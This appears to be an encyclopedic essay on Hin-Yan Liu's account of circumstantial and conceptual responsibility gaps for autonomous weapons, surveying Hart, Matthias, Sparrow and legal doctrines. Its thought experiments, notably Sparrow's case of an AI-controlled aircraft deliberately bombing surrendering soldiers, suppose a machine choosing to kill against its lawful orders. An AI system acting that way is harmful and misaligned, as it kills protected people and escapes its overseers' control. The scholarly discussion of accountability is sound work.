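# Hin-Yan Liu's "Refining Responsibility" and two kinds of responsibility gap in autonomous weapons

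## The responsibility gap before the chapter, 1968 to 2012

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a human operator chooses what it fires at. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Since the 2000s, philosophers and lawyers have disagreed about whether AWS would create such gaps, and whether that would be a reason to prohibit the weapons.

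Hin-Yan Liu is a legal scholar who researched private military companies and impunity, meaning serious harm for which no one has to answer, before turning to autonomous weapons. In 2016 he published "Refining responsibility: differentiating two types of responsibility issues raised by autonomous weapons systems", a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume that he co-edited. The debate's vocabulary dated from the 1960s, and its central argument came from two philosophical papers published in 2004 and 2007. Liu had already written on the subject in 2012.

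### Hart's four senses of responsibility

The vocabulary comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished the meanings of "responsible" in a 1967 essay and reprinted it the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. The distinctions mattered because, as Gardner explains in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), earlier writers had switched between meanings without noticing, which allowed doubtful claims to survive.

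Hart illustrated the meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson reproduces in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. He distinguished four senses:

- Role responsibility: the duties attached to a position. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew.
- Causal responsibility: having brought an outcome about, which by itself implies no blame. The captain's nightly drinking on his last voyage sank the ship, so he was responsible for its loss. He himself blamed the winter storms, and in this sense a storm can be responsible just as a person can.
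- Liability responsibility: being open to legal sanction or a duty to compensate. A criminal court found the captain responsible for his negligence, and a civil court for the lives and property lost. Hart recognised a moral version too, since the captain is also to blame for the deaths.
- Capacity responsibility: being able to understand rules, deliberate about them and conform to them. Some people thought the captain insane, but his doctors disagreed.

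Hart used the word "role" loosely. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, recalls his example of two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Each then has a role responsibility. In this broad sense, everyone who designs, tests, buys or deploys a weapon also has one.

The senses of responsibility often apply to the same person, but they can also apply separately. In one of Johnson's examples, a driver has a heart attack, fails to stop at a stop sign and causes an accident. She is causally responsible but not to blame. Under strict liability, a company may owe compensation for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. In Johnson's analysis, blame typically requires that one person had the capacity to understand and control their behaviour, failed to do what they should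 have done, and caused the harm through that failure. The sea captain met all three conditions. When an AWS kills the wrong people, the immediate cause is a machine that lacks the capacity to understand and control its behaviour, while the humans who have that capacity may have done everything their positions required.

### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines in general. His argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. He thinks control requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.

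With ordinary machines, this condition clearly divides responsibility between manufacturer and operator. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by specifying in a manual what the device will do, so that the operator can predict its behavior. In Matthias's example, an owner who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

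Some accidents are no one's fault. In Matthias's first example, a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, in a sandstorm, with a signal that takes twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society absorbs the loss. In his second example, the vehicle has software that stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, then uses these records to judge new terrain. It again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the choice that led to the fall depended on data the vehicle gathered after landing.

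Two of his other cases involve machines in everyday use. An elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child.

Matthias supports these cases with a history of programming in which the programmer's control shrinks with each technique. A programmer who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct every line. With expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored rules, she no longer controls the order of execution but can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and she can find out what it has learned only by testing its behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, removes the boundary between training and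 use, so the machine has to make mistakes while in use to improve. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. Matthias says the programmer thus changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

Matthias argues that if responsibility requires control, and neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over what a learning machine does, then it is unjust to hold either of them responsible, and there is no one else to hold responsible. Giving up the machines would avoid the problem, but he does not think that is realistic, because simpler machines could not handle such complex tasks. He therefore calls for changes in moral practice and in legislation.

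The argument is strongest for particular, unforeseen acts and weaker where the maker knew what kind of error to expect. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer, whose designers deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. When a healthy patient gets a false alarm, the designers had foreseen that kind of error and chosen it over a worse one. Matthias still excuses the programmer because the system's limits were known, but that is a different excuse from lack of foresight. He also denies that the elevator company is responsible for this one delay, though he concedes in a footnote that it might be responsible for selling such a product without proper warning.

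He also says at the outset that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. This obscures the differences between Hart's senses of responsibility. Lack of control is a good reason to withhold blame, but the law can still impose strict liability, and everyone's role responsibilities stay the same.

### Sparrow on killer robots

Matthias's paper mentions military missiles only as a passing example. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is entirely about autonomous weapons and reaches a stronger conclusion, that using them would be unethical. At the time, the United States Army was planning its Future Combat Systems, which the press described as a robot army.

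Sparrow was concerned with future weapons that would choose their own targets for their own reasons, form and revise something like beliefs and desires, and learn from experience. He was not concerned with "fire and forget" missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has picked. He took no position on whether machines would ever be fully autonomous, and asked what would follow if they came close.

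In Sparrow's test case, an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no malfunction, no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The AI had accurate information and reasons for the attack, though not ones that could justify it. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too burdensome, or the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

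The question matters to Sparrow because he thinks *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct in fighting, requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He means moral and legal responsibility, and expressly excludes merely causal responsibility. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. (Gardner later argued that this ability to explain oneself is the most basic form of responsibility, and that Hart had put too much weight on blame and its consequences.) Sparrow adds the practical reason that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible. He allows for freak accidents, but holds that a weapon which typically leaves no one responsible for the deaths it causes does not meet the requirement.

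He then considers who might be responsible, starting with the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever deploys it accepts the risk. More importantly, a system that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do after leaving home.

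The commanding officer seems a more plausible person to hold responsible, and the armed forces favoured this answer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable. But he thinks that when a weapon truly chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and past some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible for its choice. Matthias thinks the loss of prediction and control is enough to create a responsibility gap, but Sparrow also requires the weapon to be, in some sense, the author of its act.

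The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding something morally responsible means regarding it as a proper target of punishment, and that punishment must be able to make it suffer. One could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot's suffering mattered morally as much as a person's. He doubts that machines will ever meet that standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and there would be no point in sending them to die in place of human soldiers.

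Militaries might avoid the problem by having a human approve every attack. The manager of the Army project assured Sparrow by email that this was the plan. Sparrow did not expect this to last, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, an enemy can jam the link between weapon and operator, and a state that drops the requirement gains an advantage over those that keep it. Even a pilot who has the final say may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

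Sparrow's argument depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. It needs weapons autonomous enough that the officer is not responsible for what they do, but not autonomous enough to bear responsibility themselves. He illustrates this middle zone with child soldiers, and admits that its boundaries are unclear and that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". The step from the weapon's autonomy to the officer's innocence is the least secure part of the argument. Sparrow grants in a footnote that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance by creating the circumstances in which it acts. An officer who launches an AWS creates such circumstances. Later critics, such as Schieman in *The Soldier's Share*, argue from commanders' ordinary responsibility that there is no gap at all.

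### Liu's article of 2012

Liu approached the problem from a legal perspective in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* (2012), an article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He argued that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, has no suitable category for these machines. The law distinguishes weapons, which are passive tools, from combatants, who are people. An AWS makes decisions that combatants used to make, but no one can hold it accountable as a combatant. Liu noted that the International Criminal Court's statute gives it jurisdiction only over natural persons.

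Liu discusses responsibility near the end, in reply to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin had argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger and can hold their fire at the risk of their own destruction. Liu grants that this may be true but objects that Arkin's argument covers only half of what responsibility involves. He takes the two halves from the legal theorist Peter Cane. Prospective responsibility consists of the duties and obligations that apply before anyone acts, while historic responsibility concerns accountability for what has already happened.

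Liu argues that only prospective responsibility can be built into a machine. Engineers can program a weapon not to fire on people who are surrendering, and can require it to be more certain before firing than any army could expect a frightened soldier to be. They cannot program it to answer for a breach. Arkin could therefore be right that an AWS would break the law less often than a human soldier, and Liu could also be right to worry that it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for each breach that did occur.

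Prospective responsibility also needs care when applied to a weapon. A captain can understand his duty, neglect it and feel guilty about it, whereas a rule in a weapon's software constrains the weapon's behaviour. If the weapon violates the rule, that looks more like a malfunction than a breach of duty. In Hart's terms, the duty still belongs to the people who wrote the rule or relied on it.

Liu doubts that punishing the machine would make sense. He says that punishing the people nearest to it risks scapegoating them, because the machine's own decision may break the causal chain that would justify holding them responsible. He also raises a difficulty that neither Matthias nor Sparrow had stressed: lawyers look for a specific person or entity that caused a specific effect, but military technology is moving towards networks and swarms, in which no single component controls what the whole does.

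He also extends the charge of impunity to remotely operated weapons, but this is less convincing because he says elsewhere in the article that full and direct human control, even from a distance, should be a basis for responsibility. The remaining problem with remote weapons is mostly one of proof, such as establishing whether the controller or a hacker was in command at the time.

Using Hart's senses of responsibility, Liu writes early in the article that a machine can be causally responsible without the role, liability or capacity responsibility that usually goes with human action. He adds in a footnote that role responsibility may be relevant after all, because people will probably judge these weapons by whether they fulfil their objectives. But he expects that approach to fail because of a "disjuncture created between role and outcome responsibility", which will disperse responsibility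 for the consequences even further.

Liu does not explain the phrase there, and "outcome responsibility" is not one of Hart's four senses. It probably means that someone can do their job without being answerable for the result. An engineer may build the weapon to specification, an officer may launch it within her orders, and the weapon may destroy its target, but the attack may still kill civilians whom nobody's duties covered.

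## The 2016 chapter and its two kinds of gap

Liu drew the distinction between role and outcome responsibility in a single footnote of the 2012 article, then made it the basis of one of the two types of responsibility gap in the 2016 chapter.

The chapter grew out of a workshop in April 2014 at the European University Institute, near Florence, where Liu had been a fellow. He belonged to the project's steering group, according to the University of Copenhagen's profile *Hin-Yan Liu*. The chapter appears in the part of *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhuta, Beck et al., 2016) on individual responsibility, which follows a part on collective responsibility. The only other chapter in the individual responsibility part, *Autonomous weapons systems* by the legal scholar Neha Jain (2016), proposes a web of overlapping chains of responsibility. Liu's distinction gives a reason to doubt that overlapping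 duties can be enough, however many there are.

### Circumstantial and conceptual gaps

The chapter's argument can be reconstructed from the 2012 article and a 2017 article on self-driving cars, in which Liu cites the chapter for the main steps. A circumstantial gap arises from the practical situation in which people use the machine. A conceptual gap arises mainly because people confuse role responsibility with outcome responsibility, although a person can fulfil her role without settling who is responsible for the outcome. The same two names appear in the notes to *Liu on Responsibility and Discrimination in Autonomous Weapons and Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a podcast interview that the philosopher John Danaher recorded for his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions.

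Liu thinks that better implementation can resolve a circumstantial gap. For a weapon, that could mean keeping fuller records of what the system did, or giving the operator enough time to stop an attack. He thinks a conceptual gap will persist until theorists reconcile the separate concepts of responsibility.

This difference matters in deciding whether to prohibit AWS. If every gap were circumstantial, an army could answer the objection by improving its equipment and procedures. Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons would be unethical depends on a gap that good procedures cannot close.

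### Functional and discretional autonomy

Liu connects responsibility with discretional autonomy, in which a system takes over human decision-making within its domain and selects one of several courses of action based on a set of parameters. A system with functional autonomy can take only predetermined or strictly limited actions on its own.

Liu objected to AWS because they can decide whether to use violence, or heavily influence that decision. A weapon can lack this ability and still kill without anyone deciding, at that moment, to kill that person, as a landmine does. Liu noted in 2012 that people usually object to mines because they are indiscriminate or because they stay dangerous after the fighting ends. He also mentioned the Samsung SGR-A1, a guard robot that can use force with or without a human decision. If an army set such a robot to fire at anything that crossed a line, the robot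 would act without human approval but still have no discretion.

Discretion raises the question of responsibility because, Liu thinks, anyone who has it needs to justify how they use it. If a mine explodes under a farmer, it makes sense to ask why someone laid it there, but not why the mine exploded instead of doing something else. If an aircraft attacks when it could have waited or turned back, people will want to know why. An army that gives a machine this discretion hands the choice to something that cannot be answerable for it.

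In a weapon, the two kinds of autonomy can exist side by side. A drone might fly itself to an area while a human picks the target, and then it has no discretion over the thing that makes it dangerous, which is targeting. (Liu thinks the distinction collapses for self-driving cars, because ordinary driving is already dangerous to other people.)

Liu's threshold is lower than Sparrow's. Sparrow's weapons had something like beliefs and desires, whereas a weapon could select among courses of action within set parameters without anything resembling a mind. This brings the problem closer to existing technology but makes the boundary harder to draw. For example, Liu's definitions don't settle how to classify a missile that picks one ship out of a convoy by its radar profile. The missile selects among targets according to parameters, which suggests discretion, but its designers strictly limited its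 choices, which suggests functional autonomy.

### How harm can follow when everyone has done their duty

The argument for the conceptual gap starts with how a person discharges a duty. She meets the responsibility of her role by fulfilling its obligations, and depending on how a duty is worded, an appropriate effort may be enough. Suppose a test engineer must run a weapon through a set of simulated battles and report every failure. If she does this, she has done her job, whatever the weapon does later.

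Someone who fails to do what her position requires can be faulted for an omission, whereas causing harm is a commission. Liu sees an unbridgeable gulf between responsibility for omissions in a role and causal responsibility for a commission, and he concludes that harm can follow even when everyone has fulfilled their duties. He calls this simultaneous responsibility and irresponsibility, because nobody is responsible for what happened even though everyone met their responsibilities.

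People seldom notice the difference, because a human soldier usually combines the two. A pilot has a duty not to attack enemies who surrender. If he bombs them, he breaks that duty and causes their deaths in a single act, so an inquiry into his conduct also covers the deaths. When an AWS replaces him, the machine causes the deaths, but the duties stay with the people around it and are mostly duties of preparation and supervision.

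For this reason, Liu is not reassured by the claim that a human will always be ultimately responsible. The claim may well be true, since there will always be programmers and officers with duties. But they would answer for failing in those duties, and the public usually wants someone to answer for the harm itself.

Liu cites Matthias on the void that appears when a machine replaces a causally responsible human. He agrees with Matthias and Sparrow that people can influence a machine that has discretion without determining what it does. Liu adds an account of how people respond to this loss of control. They look for duties to test, warn or supervise, and treat a breach of one as a substitute for having done the deed. This substitute is unavailable when everyone has met their duties. Liu's explanation applies to all the human candidates for responsibility at once, whereas Sparrow had ruled them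 out one by one.

Liu's earlier research helps to explain why he stressed this possibility. According to the University of Copenhagen, his book *Law's Impunity* examines the idea that ordinary legal processes may be the source of impunity. Similarly, in a conceptual gap, a court could examine each person's conduct, correctly find no breach and acquit everyone, and nobody would have answered for the deaths.

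### Sparrow's surrender case in two versions

Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers can illustrate both types of gap if the details change. Liu recounts that Iraqi soldiers effectively surrendered to a remotely controlled American drone in the first Gulf War. He asks whether more autonomous weapons would recognise an attempt to surrender, with fewer people paying attention. He also sees a legal puzzle, because surrender takes place between combatants and a soldier cannot surrender to a weapon alone.

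In a lost-evidence version of the case, someone broke a duty but investigators cannot show who. The aircraft should have carried software that recognises white flags and discarded rifles, but it was not running on the day of the attack. The contractor insists that it delivered the software, while the maintenance crew says that nothing arrived. The operator could have switched the function off from the control station, but the aircraft's log has been blank since a power failure. At least one of them is at fault, but a court would have to acquit them all for lack of proof.

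This fits Liu's circumstantial type fairly well. The problem comes from the conditions in which the army used the aircraft, and a more robust log would have solved it. It also fits his view that impunity is likely where responsibility is possible but neither necessary nor certain. The match is imperfect because Liu says that uncertainty about how liability divides among users, programmers and manufacturers worsens both gaps, not that it is the circumstantial gap itself. The category presumably also covers cases where the facts are clear, such as when an operator had a duty to stop the attack but was supervising too many aircraft to notice it.

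By Liu's reasoning, part of the conceptual gap can remain even after better records have closed the circumstantial one. Suppose the log survives and shows that a technician forgot to install the software. She is responsible for forgetting to install it, and perhaps for negligence with terrible consequences, but a human pilot who bombed the same soldiers would face a charge of killing them.

In one version of the case, no human breached a duty. The designers built the aircraft not to attack soldiers who surrender, tested it to the required standard and told the army how often it still failed. The commander studied their report, chose an area without civilians and gave lawful orders. The operator watched the screen throughout and pressed the abort button as soon as the aircraft turned towards the column, but the bombs were already falling. The complete log records that the aircraft detected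 the surrender and attacked anyway, as in Sparrow's original story.

Better records would not close the conceptual gap, because they would only confirm that nobody broke a duty. Adding another supervisor would not close it either if that supervisor also did everything the job required.

Wars have always included deaths for which nobody was at fault, but the no-breach version is different. A pilot who bombs a civilian building after a reasonable mistake may also have fulfilled his duties, yet he has not committed a crime, and he can explain what he believed at the time. Danaher's essay *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses Jain's chapter, describes the typical scenario as one in which a weapon does something that would almost certainly be criminal if a human combatant had done it. The no-breach version meets this condition because the aircraft had accurate information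 and attacked people who had surrendered.

The example depends on how demanding the duties are, and so far they have been duties to take care. If the commander had a duty to guarantee that the aircraft would attack no surrendering soldier, the bombing itself would prove she had broken it, and her role responsibility and her responsibility for the outcome would coincide again. Liu leaves room for this when he says that the wording of a duty determines what satisfies it. "Unbridgeable" is therefore too strong, and it seems inconsistent with his own view that the gap will last until someone reconciles the concepts. His worry about such a guarantee would be scapegoating. He observes that "impunity" has no ready antonym and that "scapegoat" comes closest. A commander who had to answer for every wrongful attack, whatever precautions she took, would be answering for things she could neither foresee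 nor control.

### What exactly is missing

In the no-breach version, the aircraft is causally responsible for the deaths. Liu accepts that a machine can be responsible in this sense, and in 2017 he called the point uncontroversial for cars. Speaking of a void in causal responsibility is therefore misleading. The army no longer has a blameworthy agent, someone who both caused the deaths and deserves blame for them.

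Schieman starts from the same fact but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that autonomous weapons can cause moral consequences but are neither praiseworthy nor blameworthy, so their military role is that of a sophisticated tool. He thinks our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for any wrongful killing by these weapons. Someone who shares this view could say that if nobody is to blame in the no-breach version, the deaths were a misfortune, like deaths in a landslide.

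Liu's writings contain a reply to this. He distinguishes harm or damage, which may have no moral or legal significance, from wrongs and injuries, for which someone may have to answer. Anyone who only names the machine as the cause has classified the deaths as mere damage. When a machine's choice kills people, Liu thinks this could amount to a denial of human dignity. He makes the point about self-driving cars, but it seems stronger for a weapon, which selects the people it kills. The reply gives a reason, close to Sparrow's, to care that no agent is to blame, but it does not show that the problem lies in causation.

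The pairing of roles with omissions is also too simple. A guard who shoots a prisoner breaks a duty of his role by doing something. Describing the shot as a failure to refrain from shooting would make every breach of duty an omission, so the word would no longer distinguish some breaches from others. Conversely, Hart held that omissions can be causally responsible for an outcome, so a signalman who forgets to stop a train can be a cause of the crash.

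Liu also contrasts role with outcome, which avoids this difficulty. Whether a person met the standards of her position is a different question from what happened as a result of her conduct, and this holds for both acts and omissions. The conceptual gap depends only on this difference, so Liu could drop the contrast between omission and commission without losing the main argument.

The commander's decision to deploy the aircraft is harder for Liu to accommodate. Launching an aircraft is an act, and the soldiers would have lived if she had not done it. She is one of the causes of their deaths, so the humans' involvement is not limited to possible omissions. The nearest thing to an answer is Liu's 2012 suggestion that the machine's own decision may break the causal chain.

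In law, an intervening act typically breaks the chain of causation when a person performs it freely and knowingly. If a guard lets a dog loose and it bites a prisoner, the dog's behaviour does not excuse the guard. For the aircraft to break the chain, its decision would have to resemble a person's more than a dog's, and Liu's definition of discretional autonomy does not require this. His low threshold makes conceptual gaps easier to find, but it weakens the argument that a human commander did not cause the deaths. In 2012 he said only that decision-making might raise a machine's status, and that the resulting questions about responsibility were unsettled.

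The commander may escape liability even if the causal chain is intact. Human Rights Watch (2015), an advocacy organisation, argued that commanders and operators could not bear direct responsibility for the wrongful actions of a fully autonomous weapon, except in rare cases where they had the specific intention and the capability to commit crimes by misusing it. In the no-breach version, the commander helped to cause the deaths but did not intend anything unlawful, so there is still a gap because she lacked a guilty state of mind.

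A critic could instead deny that the no-breach version is possible, arguing that the commander broke a duty by launching the aircraft after its designers told her it sometimes attacks people who surrender. This is plausible if the failures were frequent, but less so if they were very rare, because human soldiers also sometimes kill prisoners, and an officer does not break a duty merely by sending well-trained soldiers into battle knowing this. However, a soldier who murders a prisoner can be put on trial. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a commander has a special duty not to use a weapon that could leave no one to put on trial, even if using it would result in fewer crimes than sending soldiers.

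## Duties, tracing and strict liability as ways to close the gap, 2016 to 2019

Lawyers already have ways to hold someone responsible when the person or thing that caused the harm cannot be. They can give more people duties, trace blame back to an earlier decision, drop the requirement of fault, or treat the weapon as its commander's instrument or subordinate. All of these can help with a circumstantial gap, which arises from how an army uses the weapon. The conceptual gap is harder to close because it arises when everyone has done their duty and the weapon has still killed people it should have spared.

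### Overlapping duties

Sparrow had ruled out the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine as bearers of responsibility. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied that the military chain of command solves the problem. A hierarchy divides responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of each. A private decides when to pull the trigger, for instance, but other people chose the mission and wrote the rules of engagement. Schulzke argues that if AWS operate within the same structure, responsibility for what they do belongs to their creators and to their civilian and military superiors.

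Assigning duties in advance is a good remedy for a circumstantial gap. In the lost-evidence case, the contractor, the maintenance crew and the operator could each blame someone else for the missing software. An army could prevent this by requiring a named officer to certify before every flight that the software is running. If she certifies it without checking, she is at fault even if the log is lost.

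Citing Schulzke, Liu describes proposals to fill the gap with overlapping responsibilities for omissions. He thinks they will fail. A duty can stand in for causal responsibility only if its content and limits are clear in advance. Liu doesn't consider this an absolute barrier, though he expects agreeing on them to take a lot of work. The bigger problem is that everyone may fulfil their duties, leaving nobody at fault. Overlap makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Suppose ten people each have a duty, and each neglects it on one mission in twenty, independently of the others. Nobody will be at fault on about 60 per cent of missions. On the rest, the lapse may have had nothing to do with any deaths.

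Schulzke could answer that superiors are responsible for what they decide as well as what they neglect. A general who orders an assault is responsible for it even though other people do the shooting. But she shares that responsibility with soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial if they obey it. When an AWS replaces the soldiers, nobody is left at the lowest level of the hierarchy. Schulzke's proposal then depends on whether ordering an attack makes the general responsible for a massacre she neither ordered nor had reason to expect.

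### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment he hits a pedestrian. He is still to blame, because he was in control when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, and the Philosophical Disquisitions interview with Liu discussed it as a possible solution to the conceptual gap. For an AWS, the earlier decision would usually be the order to launch it.

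Himmelreich (2019) similarly argues that commanders can have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, which he thinks the argument for a responsibility gap assumes they lack. His claim covers only cases in which the commander has a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon and only deployment carries a risk of harm. She can't control which target the weapon selects, but she can prevent the harm by not deploying it. Himmelreich sets aside the question of what she needs to know.

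This is a strong reply to Matthias and Sparrow, who both rely on the commander's lack of control. It is weaker against Liu, whose conceptual gap depends on the absence of fault. The drunk driver was both in control and doing something wrong when he started drinking. The commander in the no-breach version was also in control when she ordered the launch, but tracing leads back only to a careful decision. Tracing would still find fault if launching an unpredictable weapon were always reckless, but Miller argues that unpredictability does not necessarily rule out the morally acceptable use of these weapons under some restricted conditions.

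When the earlier decision was reckless, tracing achieves more than a list of duties can, because it makes the person responsible for the resulting harm. The drunk driver is responsible for the pedestrian's death as well as for the drinking. Similarly, a commander who launched an aircraft knowing that it often bombed surrendering soldiers could be responsible for the deaths it then caused. Tracing therefore partly bridges the gulf that Liu calls unbridgeable.

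Liu expresses doubts about tracing in a footnote on self-driving cars. He imagines a passenger who gets drunk on purpose so that nobody can expect her to supervise the car. The law usually treats such conduct as recklessness. But her only job was to step in if something went wrong, so Liu thinks she would be responsible only for failing to intervene. That seems right for a passenger but is less convincing for a commander, who starts the attack.

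### Strict liability

Strict liability requires no fault, so a state could owe compensation for every unlawful death its AWS caused. This closes both gaps as far as money is concerned. The victims' families in the lost-evidence case wouldn't have to prove who failed to install the software, and families in the no-breach version would receive compensation even though there is no failure to prove.

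Liu sees advantages in this approach for self-driving cars. If the harm counts only as damage, an insurance scheme can compensate the victim quickly, and courts don't have to stretch the idea of responsibility to find a culprit. He suggests that compensation law might be able to handle these cases, and that criminal law, which focuses on individual mental states, could usefully stay out. But he cautions that compensation treats the harm as a loss to make good and may leave a wrong unrecognised. This matters more for weapons, because paying the families of soldiers killed while surrendering doesn't settle whether anyone deserves punishment. Punishing someone who wasn't at fault would also be unjust.

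Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to remove the injustice through consent. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, and propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for the actions of autonomous machines. A general who volunteers has less reason to complain than one a court picks out afterwards. Her promise also gives her a reason to be careful about which weapons she accepts responsibility for.

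The proposal partly meets Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death. It does less for relatives who want an explanation, because the general may not know why the machine attacked. Consent also doesn't make the general guilty, just as agreeing to serve his brother's prison sentence doesn't make a man guilty of his brother's crime.

### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow used child soldiers as an example of the middle zone between a tool and a responsible agent. Children can make a wide range of decisions, and in 2007 he thought them far more autonomous than any existing robot. It is not appropriate to punish them, because they don't understand the full moral significance of what they do. The officers who send them into action also don't fully control them.

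According to Sparrow, responsibility is problematic when a child is sent to kill because the child could decide to do something else, not because children are unreliable. A child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. If Sparrow is right, better engineering would not solve the problem for autonomous weapons. Even if an AWS almost never attacked the wrong target, it would still be unclear who was responsible when it did.

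The comparison also suggests a remedy, because international law holds adults responsible for using children in war. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting and conscripting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he controlled each child's decisions. A treaty could likewise make it a crime to deploy certain AWS, and a commander who deployed one would then have broken a duty even if she took every precaution. But her crime would be the deployment, as Lubanga's was recruiting and using children, and neither conviction would establish who was responsible for a particular killing. This is the point of Liu's distinction between a role and an outcome.

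Child soldiers also differ from machines because they are people, and often victims of the adults who recruited them. Jeff McMahan's *Child Soldiers* (2007) therefore asks whether the ignorance and duress in which they usually act can ever make it permissible for them to fight, even in an unjust war. Recruiting a child would be wrong even if the child never fired a shot. Deploying an AWS does not wrong the machine, so a ban has to rest on the danger to other people or on the responsibility gap itself.

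### The criminal law doctrines in Jain's chapter

Jain treats an AWS as partly a weapon and partly a combatant. Many people contribute to what it does, and she thinks no single account of responsibility covers them all, so her chapter examines several legal doctrines. Danaher's essay on the chapter explains how these doctrines apply to two kinds of autonomy. A strongly autonomous robot acts for reasons of its own and in light of its experience. A robot with emergent autonomy responds to sensor data and uses probabilistic reasoning to learn and correct errors, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

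Danaher also describes two responsibility gaps, but distinguishes them by where the chain of responsibility breaks, while Liu distinguishes them by why it breaks. Danaher's first gap is between the robot and the crime, because a robot is not a fit subject of responsibility. The second is between the robot and the commander, because she may not have foreseen, authorised or controlled what it did. In Liu's terms, this second gap could be circumstantial, if her screen failed to show her what was happening, or conceptual, if she did everything her role required.

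Danaher illustrates the doctrine of innocent agency with a woman called Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Grace is guilty of the killing and her son is innocent. Some legal systems, and the International Criminal Court's statute, recognise a related doctrine of perpetration through another person, which covers people who use coercion, exploit someone's mistake or control an organisation. Under these doctrines, a commander who sends an AWS to kill prisoners is responsible for the deaths and not just for a breach of duty. The law can therefore connect a person to an outcome that something else brought about, provided she intended it or knew it would happen, but in the no-breach version the commander did neither.

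Command responsibility requires less. A superior is liable if she had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. For military commanders, negligence can be enough, so an officer who ignored reports of earlier attacks on surrendering soldiers could be liable. But the doctrine is hard to apply to a machine. An autonomous weapon may lack the state of mind needed to commit a crime, in which case there is no subordinate's crime for her to prevent, and she can't punish the weapon afterwards. Lawyers also disagree about whether a superior convicted under the doctrine is guilty of the subordinate's crime or of a separate offence of failing to act. On the second view, Liu's conceptual gap remains even when the superior is convicted.

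With emergent autonomy, most of the argument is about recklessness and negligence. A reckless person recognises a substantial risk and disregards it, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Danaher points out that a risk most people would call substantial may seem routine to a soldier. Every commander knows that an AWS might kill the wrong people, and Danaher asks whether this general knowledge is enough for liability or whether the commander must have recognised the specific danger that came about. If courts require specific knowledge, few commanders will be liable for surprising behaviour. If general knowledge is enough, almost any use of an AWS could expose a commander to prosecution, which might deter armies from using the weapons at all. Danaher notes that campaigners against killer robots might welcome that result.

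### Impunity and scapegoating

Liu studies impunity, but he also objects to such low standards because they produce scapegoats. In 2017 he warned against a zealous pursuit of "somebody, anybody" to hold responsible, and called the result accountability "unhinged to control, foresight and due diligence".

A legal system can produce impunity and scapegoating at once by assigning too much responsibility to one person and too little to others. Suppose a court convicts the technician who forgot to install the surrender software, and treats her as if she had killed the soldiers herself. The public may feel that someone has been held to account, and lose interest in the officials who bought an aircraft that could unlawfully kill surrendering soldiers because of one forgotten installation.

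The warning applies most clearly to criminal punishment without fault, including punishment for breaking a guarantee that nobody could keep. It applies less to making a state pay compensation, which doesn't label anyone a criminal, or to punishing a commander who knowingly takes an outrageous risk, since that commander is not a scapegoat.

### Self-driving cars and the duty to intervene

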